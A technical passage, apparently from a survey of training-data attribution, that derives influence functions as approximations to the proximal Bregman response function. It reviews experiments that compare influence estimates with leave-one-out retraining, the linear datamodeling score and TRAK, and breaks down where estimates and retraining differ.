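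A network with one weight shows the difference. It multiplies its input by $\theta$ twice, so the input 1 gives the output $\theta^2$. The target is 4, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-4)^2$, and training stopped at $\theta=1$. The gradient there is $-6$ and the Hessian is $-2$, so dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives a slope of 3. The influence formula would therefore move $\theta$ up, towards a better fit, when the example loses weight. Adding a damping of 0.25 to the Hessian does not change the sign. Giving the example less weight should instead make the fit worse, and the Gauss-Newton matrix gives that result. The divergence from the current output of 1 is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-1)^2$, and its second derivative at $\theta=1$ is 4, which equals the Gauss-Newton value $(2\theta)^2$. With this matrix and the same damping, the slope is $-6/4.25$, so $\theta$ moves down and the output moves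 away from the target.

The rest of the proof follows the earlier derivation. At the minimum of the PBRF objective the gradient is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^{\top}e_i+\lambda(\theta-\theta^s)-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$, which the implicit function theorem permits because $G+\lambda I$ is invertible, gives

$$r_{\text{PBRF}}'(0)=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

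Multiplying by $1/N$ and by the test gradient gives the influence estimate that practitioners use for networks. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix were added to the formula as numerical fixes, yet together they give the exact influence for constrained unlearning.

The proof requires the outputs to be smooth functions of the weights near $\theta^s$, the loss to be smooth and convex in the outputs, and $\lambda$ to be positive. It does not require training to have converged or the loss to be convex in the weights. Many networks have kinks where derivatives do not exist. For these networks, Choi and colleagues restrict the argument to regions between the kinks.

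The result also changes how to interpret the inverse matrix. Flat directions in the classical formula are those in which the training loss barely changes, whereas in the PBRF they are those in which the model's predictions on the training inputs barely change. This is because $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ approximates the average divergence in those predictions caused by a small change $\delta$ in the weights. Dixon and colleagues explain that an example has a large influence on a test prediction when it can change that prediction with relatively little change to what the model already does.

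Since the proof uses only the gradient of the final term, that term can describe edits other than removing an example. In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) adapted it to networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph by passing information along its edges. Their final term raises the loss on the original graph and lowers it on a graph with one edge added or deleted, so the estimate uses the difference between the gradients of the two losses. The estimate also needs a separate term for the direct effect of the edge, because changing an edge alters the predictions even if the weights stay the same.

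### The linearized PBRF

The influence estimate is the tangent to the PBRF at $\varepsilon=0$. It is also the exact solution of a simpler problem, the linearized PBRF. Obtaining that problem takes three replacements. A straight-line function of the weights stands in for the network's outputs:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta,x_i)=f(\theta^s,x_i)+J_i(\theta-\theta^s).$$

A quadratic expansion around the current outputs stands in for the loss inside each divergence:

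$$\ell_{i,\text{quad}}(y)=\ell_i(y^s)+\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)+\tfrac12(y-y^s)^{\top}H_i(y-y^s).$$

Finally, the loss on $z$ becomes its tangent at $\theta^s$. (Bae and colleagues print the quadratic expansion without the factor of $\tfrac12$. Taken literally, that would put $2G$ where the influence formula has $G$.)

With $\delta=\theta-\theta^s$, and leaving out a constant, the objective becomes

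$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}(G+\lambda I)\,\delta-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^{\top}\delta.$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\delta=\varepsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

which is the influence function's estimate of the shift in the weights, for every value of $\varepsilon$. Linearization error is the difference between this shift and that of the full PBRF. It can arise from any of the replacements, and it tends to grow with $\varepsilon$.

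Replacing the loss on $z$ with its tangent ignores the loss's curvature. Choi and colleagues restore an approximation to this curvature in a method for groups of removed examples, much as the Newton step did for retraining in the previous section. Curvature also makes the effects of several examples interact, so effects that add up in the linearized problem need not do so in the full PBRF.

### A model stopped early

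The five numbers bring these quantities together. Training stopped at $\theta^s=3$, the damping is 0.25, and the example to remove is the 10. Its gradient is $3-10=-7$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1, so the influence estimate is

$$\frac15\times\frac{-7}{1+0.25}=-1.12.$$

For squared error, the divergence on every example is half the squared distance between the new prediction and the current one, so the full PBRF objective is

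$$\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2+\tfrac{0.25}{2}(\theta-3)^2-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(\theta-10)^2.$$

Its minimum is at a shift of $-7\varepsilon/(1.25-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, that is $-1.4/1.05$, or about $-1.33$, and the adjusted model predicts 1.67.

Retraining to convergence on the other four numbers moves the model from 3 to their mean, 2.5, a shift of $-0.5$. The influence estimate of $-1.12$ is more than twice as large. The $-0.5$ is the sum of two shifts. Further training on all the data would have moved the model from 3 to 4, a shift of $+1$, and removing the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2.5, a shift of $-1.5$. The PBRF leaves out the first shift because it replaces the targets with the model's current predictions.

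The $-0.5$ would mislead a developer who wants the effect of the 10 alone, and who would do better to compare two models that have had the same amount of training. If gradient descent had started at 0 and taken the same number of steps on the average loss of the four remaining numbers, it would have stopped at 1.875, a shift of $-1.125$. This is close to the influence estimate only by coincidence, since a different damping would have given a different estimate. The misleading $+1$ comes from running the second training longer than the first, so giving both models the same amount of training excludes it, as the PBRF also does.

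The remaining gap between $-1.12$ and $-1.33$ is linearization error. Because the model's outputs are linear in the weight and the loss is quadratic, all of this error comes from ignoring the curvature of the loss on the 10. That example contributes 0.2 of the total curvature of 1.25, or 0.16 of it, and dividing the estimate by $1-0.16$ gives the PBRF shift exactly. This is the leverage correction from the previous section with damping included in the total curvature. Adding a second copy of the 10 instead of removing the first would only flip the sign of the influence estimate, to $+1.12$, but the PBRF would shift by $+0.97$, a smaller change than for removal.

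### How much the target depends on damping

The PBRF contains $\lambda$, so choosing the damping means choosing the target. Retraining the five-number model gives a shift of $-0.5$ whatever the damping. The other two quantities change with it:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Influence estimate | PBRF shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.40 | −1.75 |
| 0.25 | −1.12 | −1.33 |
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.29 |

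The estimate is 80% of the PBRF shift without damping and 96% of it with a damping of 4. Strong damping holds the model so close to its current weights that its response is nearly linear. Bae and colleagues note that higher damping reduces linearization error but makes the target less like undamped warm-start retraining. A close match with the PBRF is therefore more informative at low damping, because higher damping improves the match by making the predicted change smaller. With a damping of 1.8, the influence estimate would be exactly $-0.5$, the same as retraining, but only because the penalty happens to shrink it by the right amount.

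In a model with many weights, damping can change the ranking of examples as well as the size of the estimates. Suppose the gradient of training example A points along a direction with curvature 1, and its dot product with the test gradient is 1. The gradient of example B points along a direction with curvature 0.0001, and its dot product with the test gradient is 0.01. With a damping of 0.001, the scores before dividing by $N$ are about 1.0 for A and 9.1 for B, so B ranks first. With a damping of 0.1, they are about 0.9 and 0.1, so A ranks first.

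As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the curvature stops mattering. Dixon and colleagues show that the score, multiplied by $\lambda$ to keep it from vanishing, then reduces to the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how similar the examples are. Two researchers who use different damping on the same network are estimating different counterfactuals, even if both report agreement with "the PBRF".

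### Penalties, not guarantees

The objective penalizes large changes in the model's other predictions but does not rule them out. In the five-number model, a single weight sets every prediction, so fitting the 10 less well also changes the prediction for the other four numbers, and the shift of $-1.33$ does so despite both penalties. A network with many weights can usually raise the loss on $z$ with a smaller penalty, but its predictions on similar training examples will still change if that raises the loss on $z$ enough. The divergence term also covers only the training inputs, so on a test image only the distance penalty and the weights that the image shares with training inputs limit the change.

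The formula matches the slope of the PBRF at $\varepsilon=0$. Removing an example takes a finite step to $\varepsilon=1/N$, and the PBRF's curvature over that step depends on the network. The objective may also have more than one minimum by then, as Choi and colleagues caution, in which case the proof describes only the solution that continues smoothly from $\theta^s$. A researcher can check a given case by minimizing the PBRF objective numerically, starting from $\theta^s$. This requires a separate optimization for every removed example, so it is better suited to testing influence estimates than to replacing them.

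Such a check does not show whether the PBRF is the right quantity to estimate. Grosse and colleagues tested their language-model estimates against it but did not investigate how well it captures the effects of training that they ultimately wanted to understand. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained weights, they expected influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganization of how the whole model represents its inputs. If the network needed a training example early on to develop an ability but no longer depends on that example, constrained unlearning at the end of training may show almost no effect.

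## Experiments that retrain the model

In most tests on logistic regression, influence estimates agree closely with leave-one-out retraining. For neural networks, the reported correlations range from 0.97 to almost zero, depending on the network, its regularization and the examples removed. Most experiments that remove one example at a time continue training from the finished weights, while those that remove many usually train from scratch. Influence estimates can therefore score high in one kind of experiment and low in the other.

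### The first tests

Koh and Liang started with a logistic regression model with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, positive or negative, and retrained without each of them in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss on the test image matched closely. Retraining this model leads to the same weights from any starting point, because the regularized loss has only one minimum.

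Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps of training on a tenth of MNIST. Another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The loss did not curve upward in every direction, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed that image and continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.86.

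The estimates can therefore track the largest effects in a small network that violates the theory's assumptions. The correlation is weaker evidence about the size of those effects. The network was still improving, so each measured change combined the effect of removing an image with the effect of 30,000 more training steps. If the extra training changes the test loss by the same amount in every run, it adds a constant to all 100 measurements and does not change the correlation.

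Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink like those in many neural networks. The ordinary influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of the 100 most influential images. When they replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining the original classifier rose to 0.95.

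### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) looked beyond the one small convolutional network in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network with a single hidden layer of five units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps and picked the test flower with the highest loss. Each time they removed a training example, they retrained from the finished weights for 7,500 steps. They measured the correlation over the top sixth of the training examples.

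With weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation was 0.508 with a damping of 0.001. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and it dropped considerably in networks eight layers deep. Replacing the exact Hessian with the usual step-by-step approximation lowered the correlations only slightly, so numerical inversion was not the main problem. Basu and colleagues suspected linearization error, because the largest curvature of the loss rose with depth.

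They then tested image classifiers, choosing for each network the test images with the highest and median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, each time retraining from the finished weights for 6% of the original number of steps. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is an early convolutional network, and the VGG and ResNet models are deeper ones whose names include the number of layers. The Spearman correlations were as follows.

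| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
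| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network did about as well as Koh and Liang's, and the larger ones did much worse on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18 all had higher correlations without weight decay than with it, so weight decay does not always help. Each correlation comes from a single test image and 40 removals. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers have a Spearman correlation above 0.31 or below -0.31 about one time in twenty. Most of the MNIST results for the VGG and ResNet models are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, and the differences between neighbouring rows may be chance.

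Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and picked two test images at random. They removed each of the 50 most influential training images in turn and retrained from the finished weights for two more passes through the data, about 5% of the original training time. The correlations between the influence estimates and the retraining results were all below 0.15.

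They then ran a control, continuing training for the same two passes without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly as much as 0.679. A change common to all the retraining runs would cancel out of the correlation, but the measured effects also varied a lot from run to run, and that variation would not cancel. The ImageNet experiment therefore could not measure leave-one-out effects reliably, so its result doesn't show how good the influence estimates were. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

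They also checked whether the warm start was a fair substitute for training from scratch. The two procedures ended at similar weights, and the influence estimates correlated about equally well with the results of both. Similar correlations don't establish that the two procedures agree, because two lists can each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third and a correlation of $-0.5$ with each other. Bae and colleagues later compared influence estimates with both kinds of retraining and with the PBRF.

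### How the choice of examples changes the correlation

All these experiments removed examples with large estimated effects. Basu and colleagues showed how much this matters by repeating Koh and Liang's MNIST experiment. For each test image, they used the 100 most influential training images and, separately, 100 around the 30th percentile of influence. With weight decay, the correlations were high for the most influential images and much lower for the others. Even for the most influential images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

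Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates are precise only for the most influential examples. Noise in the retraining could produce the same pattern even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose the test loss varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 units. If the true effects in a group of examples have a standard deviation of 10, perfect estimates would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the measurements. In a group whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation would be only 0.24. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to retrain several times without each example and average the results.

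Selecting examples by absolute influence can also inflate a correlation, because the selected group then contains only strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples. Suppose the effects cluster around $+1$ and $-1$, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each cluster. An estimator that gets every sign right but orders the examples within each cluster at random would still have a Pearson correlation of about 0.92. A developer could use it to find out which of the selected images are harmful, but not which is the most harmful.

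An experiment that removes only the examples with the largest influence estimates can detect overestimates, but it cannot show how many important examples have estimates near zero. In the two-weight model that fits its data exactly, for example, the second training point has an influence estimate of zero, although cold-start retraining without it changes a prediction from 2 to 1. Removing examples at random would reveal such points, but most of the retraining runs would test examples with hardly any effect.

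Strong regularization also affects the comparison because it changes the network as well as the influence estimates, whereas damping changes only the estimates. Weight decay raises the curvature of the training objective equally in every direction, which makes the Hessian easier to invert, reduces leverage and makes retraining more likely to end at a nearby minimum. When Basu and colleagues trained the Iris network without weight decay, they compared a damped estimate with retraining that had no corresponding penalty, so part of the fall in correlation from 0.97 to 0.508 may come from comparing two different targets. A high correlation in a strongly regularized network is also weak evidence about the same network without regularization. More weight decay does not always help, since the correlations in the small convolutional network began to fall once the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.01.

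### Was the test at fault?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the validation procedures might explain the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. The correlation did not change significantly with depth or width, although the largest curvature of the loss increased with both. They concluded that rising curvature does not explain poor influence estimates, and that Basu and colleagues had seen a trend because they reported no statistical tests.

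Their experiment differed from the original in ways that may matter. They removed the 40 training examples with the highest loss, and they calculated influence and retrained using only the last layer's weights. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression, which has a convex loss. Depth can then affect the result only by changing the features that the last layer receives. Finding no depth effect under these conditions is little evidence about estimates that use all the weights of a deep network.

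Epifano and colleagues also got poor results with larger datasets. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with weight decay, removed the 40 most influential examples one at a time, and retrained from the already trained weights. Over ten repetitions, only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They gave two reasons to be cautious in interpreting such results.

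A high Spearman correlation can mislead. An Iris network and an MNIST network both scored about 0.85, but the estimated effects closely followed the actual ones only on Iris, apart from a difference in scale. On MNIST, many of the estimates were far from the actual effects. This problem cannot explain low scores, because Spearman correlation ignores errors in size and so usually makes an estimator look better than a direct comparison would.

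Epifano and colleagues had a stronger objection to warm-start retraining. After an example was removed, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply during retraining on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. The influence function describes only a small move from that minimum. Removing one example also changes the objective much less in a large dataset, since each example has a weight of about 0.0066 in Iris and 0.000016 in MNIST, so other differences between the runs can more easily outweigh the effect of the removal. Epifano and colleagues concluded that the low correlations do not show that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. Tests with these flaws also cannot show that the explanations are accurate.

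Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, still used single removals. They retrained ResNet18 and ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 on ImageNet, leaving out each of the 30 most influential images one at a time. The standard estimates correlated poorly with the results. Their own estimator, which adds up changes in influence during training, came much closer. The experiment has the same selection problem as the earlier ones, with even fewer removals. Estimates can closely match the effects of removing single ImageNet images only if the runs differ in little except the missing image, and Basu and colleagues could not obtain a stable measurement on that dataset.

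### Removing half the training data

If removing one example has too small an effect to measure, a researcher can remove thousands. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does this by retraining the model on random subsets of the data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023) to test whether a method's scores can predict how a model's outputs change with its training set. They argued that measuring the true effects of single examples would take too much computation for large models and datasets. They also rejected the easier test of having people inspect the top-ranked images, because people tend to judge by visual similarity, which need not match influence on the model. They rejected testing the scores on a task such as finding wrong labels, also an easier option, because success depends on the details of the task.

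For each dataset, Park and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data. They trained five models from scratch on each subset and averaged the models' log-odds of the correct label. They used the same 500 models to test every attribution method on 2,000 test examples.

This design largely removes the selection problem. If the effects of training examples added up, the Pearson correlation over many random half-size subsets would equal the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true effects of all training examples, including those with estimates near zero. The LDS uses rank correlation instead, but the two are close for sums of many small effects. To score well, an estimator must therefore be accurate across the whole dataset, not just on the 100 examples it ranks highest.

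Training each model on a random half of the data also changes the quantity being tested, which becomes an example's average effect when half of the others are missing. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of the mislabelled seven. A random half contains about five of them, and fewer than one subset in a thousand contains none, so an experiment with 100 subsets will probably never test the removal of all ten. A method could therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing them all.

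Park and colleagues tested ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and on two of its classes, ResNet18 on ImageNet, and BERT, a language model, on judging whether a sentence answers a question. Estimators based on influence functions did poorly on standard image and language tasks. The best existing method was datamodels, which trains models on many random subsets and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the examples in each subset. Fitting this regression is almost the same task as the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and the method can require tens of thousands of training runs.

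Their own method, TRAK, was about as accurate as datamodels and needed less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It has five steps:

1. Replace the network's output with a straight-line function of the weights around the finished model. Training the network then becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the output.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions of numbers to a manageable length, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
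3. Apply a simplified Newton step for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on few training examples.

For one model, the score of training example $i$ after the third step is

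$$\phi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient for that example, $\Phi$ is the matrix of all these gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Park and colleagues left out the leverage correction because it made little difference in their experiments. They note that one can also derive this score from an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

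TRAK's advantage over the other influence estimators therefore more likely comes from averaging over several models than from its formula, which is not fundamentally different. Averaging is likely to help because the LDS compares the estimates with outputs that are themselves averaged over training runs. Park and colleagues also choose the amount of shrinkage in the fifth step by maximizing the LDS on the models they have trained, so TRAK is partly tuned to predict retraining. Both choices help a developer who wants to know how training on other subsets would change the typical prediction, but they are less helpful for finding out why one particular classifier misread a seven.

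*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyzes the error from each of TRAK's approximations. Replacing the model with a linear approximation causes substantial error, but the scores still distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The Newton-step approximation adds negligible error. Compressing the gradients can add a lot, and if the compressed gradients are too short, the scores may no longer identify the influential examples. The formal results cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many of the networks people use TRAK on.

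### Does more accurate curvature help?

If retraining is the wrong target for influence functions, computing the Hessian more accurately may not improve their predictions of retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The training data was 1,617 images of digits, each 8×8 pixels. They trained 5,000 models for each setting, 50 from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the data.

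They compared five matrices, each a further simplification of the one before:

- the exact Hessian
- the Gauss-Newton matrix
- a block-diagonal version of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores interactions between layers
- EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's block using two much smaller matrices and then corrects the curvature along each of the resulting directions
- K-FAC, which uses the same directions without the correction

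More accurate curvature generally predicted retraining better. The exact Hessian usually had an LDS at least as high as the Gauss-Newton matrix, and K-FAC usually had the lowest. Which approximation step caused most of the fall in LDS depended on how long the network had trained. The next table breaks down the total fall from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

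| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Approximating each layer's block (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After ten epochs (passes through the training data), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 3.5% of the total error in the curvature but almost three quarters of the fall in LDS. This fits the theory, in which the formula for retraining uses the Hessian and the formula for the PBRF uses the Gauss-Newton matrix. As training converges, the two matrices become more alike, and the difference in LDS shrinks accordingly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the derivation for retraining requires the network to be at a minimum, and after ten epochs it is nowhere near one.

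The LDS fell with depth for every matrix, including the exact Hessian, while width had little effect. This supports Basu and colleagues' finding on depth, and the evidence is stronger because Hong and colleagues trained from scratch and averaged over 50 runs. However, all the networks in that comparison trained for 100 epochs, so the deeper ones may also have been further from convergence. More accurate curvature brings influence estimates closer to retraining results, but a gap remains even with the exact Hessian.

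Hong and colleagues used no damping and ignored every direction whose curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value. They did not test other thresholds. They caution that their ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models, convolutional networks or transformers.

### Removing a feature or a fact from a language model's training text

Training a language model thousands of times on random subsets of its data usually takes too much compute. Sindlinger and colleagues instead trained two models, one on the full data and one on the data without any text that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact. If only the first model learned the feature or fact, they checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences near the top.

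They trained models of the GPT-2 type, an older and fairly small design, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The two models in a pair started from the same initial weights but read their training text in different orders. The four grammatical features were:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns that agree with their subject, such as "himself" for a boy
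- restrictions on word order in questions, called wh-island effects
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a model had learned a feature by checking whether it gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 5.6 billion tokens of training data, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on negative polarity items from 86% to 54%, and on wh-island effects from 58.7% to 44.5%. With 68 million tokens, removing the sentences with reflexives raised accuracy on reflexives by 3.6 points, so at that data size the removed sentences had not measurably taught the model the feature.

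Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and filtered out every sentence that mentioned both entities, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training text fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for a general collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. In the general collection, 52 facts went from right to wrong, but the net drop was only about 22 of the 601 supported facts, which suggests that about 30 others went from wrong to right. They attribute such gains to the multiple-choice test, where removing one city also removes a tempting wrong answer to questions about other countries. Each setting had only one pair of models, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes in both directions.

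They calculated influence scores only for the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each question they ranked a sample of five million training sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on the correct answer and its influence on an incorrect one. For facts, the ranking also included the removed sentences. They compared K-FAC with two simpler methods. GradSim measures the similarity of two gradients without using curvature, and TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of the training sentences and the questions. Their baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the question. The table gives the largest share of target sentences that any influence method placed among its top ten.

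| Target | Training text | Best share in top ten | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | General, 5.6 billion tokens | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Wh-island effects | General, 5.6 billion tokens | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | General, 5.6 billion tokens | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives | General, 5.6 billion tokens | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
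| Facts | General, 5.6 billion tokens | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts | Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that curvature matters. K-FAC did nearly as well as TrackStar on facts. BM25 got a perfect score on reflexives, but that task is easy for a word search because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun, and BM25 finds other sentences with the same pronoun.

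A developer often has no matching pair of correct and incorrect answers. For quantifiers, wh-island effects and facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as using both sentences. For negative polarity items and reflexives, the incorrect sentence was essential.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were also related to the question. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee lacks a reflexive but links the boy to a masculine pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these related sentences, so nobody knows whether they had helped the model learn the answer.

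The experiment therefore tests relevance rather than the size of a leave-one-out effect. Retraining showed that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but removing any one of them might have changed nothing. The scores could not have predicted the size of an effect because Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, to keep a few very large gradients from dominating the ranking. A method that perfectly approximates constrained unlearning could do well on this test, and so could one that approximates retraining, since both would probably rank sentences with the right grammatical feature highly. Such a ranking may be enough for someone searching a training set for the source of a behaviour.

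## Experiments that separate a different question from an inaccurate answer

An influence estimate can match retraining poorly because it is inaccurate or because it has a different target. To separate these causes, Bae and colleagues went from cold-start retraining to the computed estimate in five steps, training the models in between. They changed one thing at each step and measured how far the model's outputs moved.

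### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

The chain consists of six models, each with the same example $z$ removed. As before, $\theta^s$ stands for the finished model's weights.

| Model | What the optimizer minimizes | Starting weights | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | The loss without $z$ | Original initial weights | – |
| Warm-start retraining | The same | $\theta^s$ | Warm-start gap |
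| Damped warm-start retraining | The same, plus a penalty on distance from $\theta^s$ | $\theta^s$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Changes in the predictions on the training inputs, plus the same penalty, minus the weighted loss on $z$ | $\theta^s$ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | A quadratic approximation to the PBRF objective | $\theta^s$ | Linearization error |
| Influence estimate | Nothing; a solver approximates the linearized solution | – | Solver error |

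Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" because they would remain even if an optimizer solved every problem exactly. The last two are "errors" because they come from approximating the solution to a fixed problem. The solver was LiSSA, one of the iterative methods Koh and Liang used to avoid inverting the matrix. Stopping LiSSA early acts like extra damping, so solver error can also slightly change the problem being solved.

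The single-weight model from the previous sections shows how the steps combine. The data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, training stopped at 3, the damping is 0.25, and the 10 is the example to remove. If every optimization runs to its minimum, both kinds of retraining end at 2.5, damped retraining at 2.62, the PBRF at 1.67 and the linearized PBRF at 1.88. With an exact solver, the influence estimate is also 1.88. The five differences between consecutive values are 0, 0.12, 0.95, 0.21 and 0. They add up to 1.28, but the estimate and the retrained model differ by only 0.62, because some steps lower the prediction and others raise it. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the total difference.

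The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order of the steps. If we replaced the training loss first and then added the damping, the non-convergence gap in this example would be 1.25 instead of 0.95, and the proximity gap would be 0.42 instead of 0.12.

### How large the steps are

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network on all the data for $K$ epochs, picked 20 training examples at random and measured every step of the chain for each one. The runs that began at $\theta^s$ continued for another $K/2$ epochs. The cold-start runs lasted $1.5K$ epochs, so every retrained model had the same total training. These runs followed the base network's batch order for the first $K$ epochs. The size of each step is the average distance between the two models' outputs over the training set.

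The models were small. They included logistic regressions, fully connected networks with two hidden layers (multilayer perceptrons), an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images, four convolutional networks, and a two-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The perceptrons and convolutional networks used only a tenth of MNIST. The next table shows some of the results. The Concrete dataset is a small regression problem about concrete strength, and FashionMNIST contains images of clothing.

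| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
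| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Sizes can be compared only within a row, because the models differ in the number and scale of their outputs. Linearization and solver error make up about 5% of the sum in the transformer and less than 1% in the table's other neural networks. Convolutional networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset followed the same pattern, with proximity and non-convergence gaps between 2.9 and 6.5 and linearization errors of at most 0.001. Bae and colleagues conclude that the mismatch with retraining comes mainly from a difference in targets.

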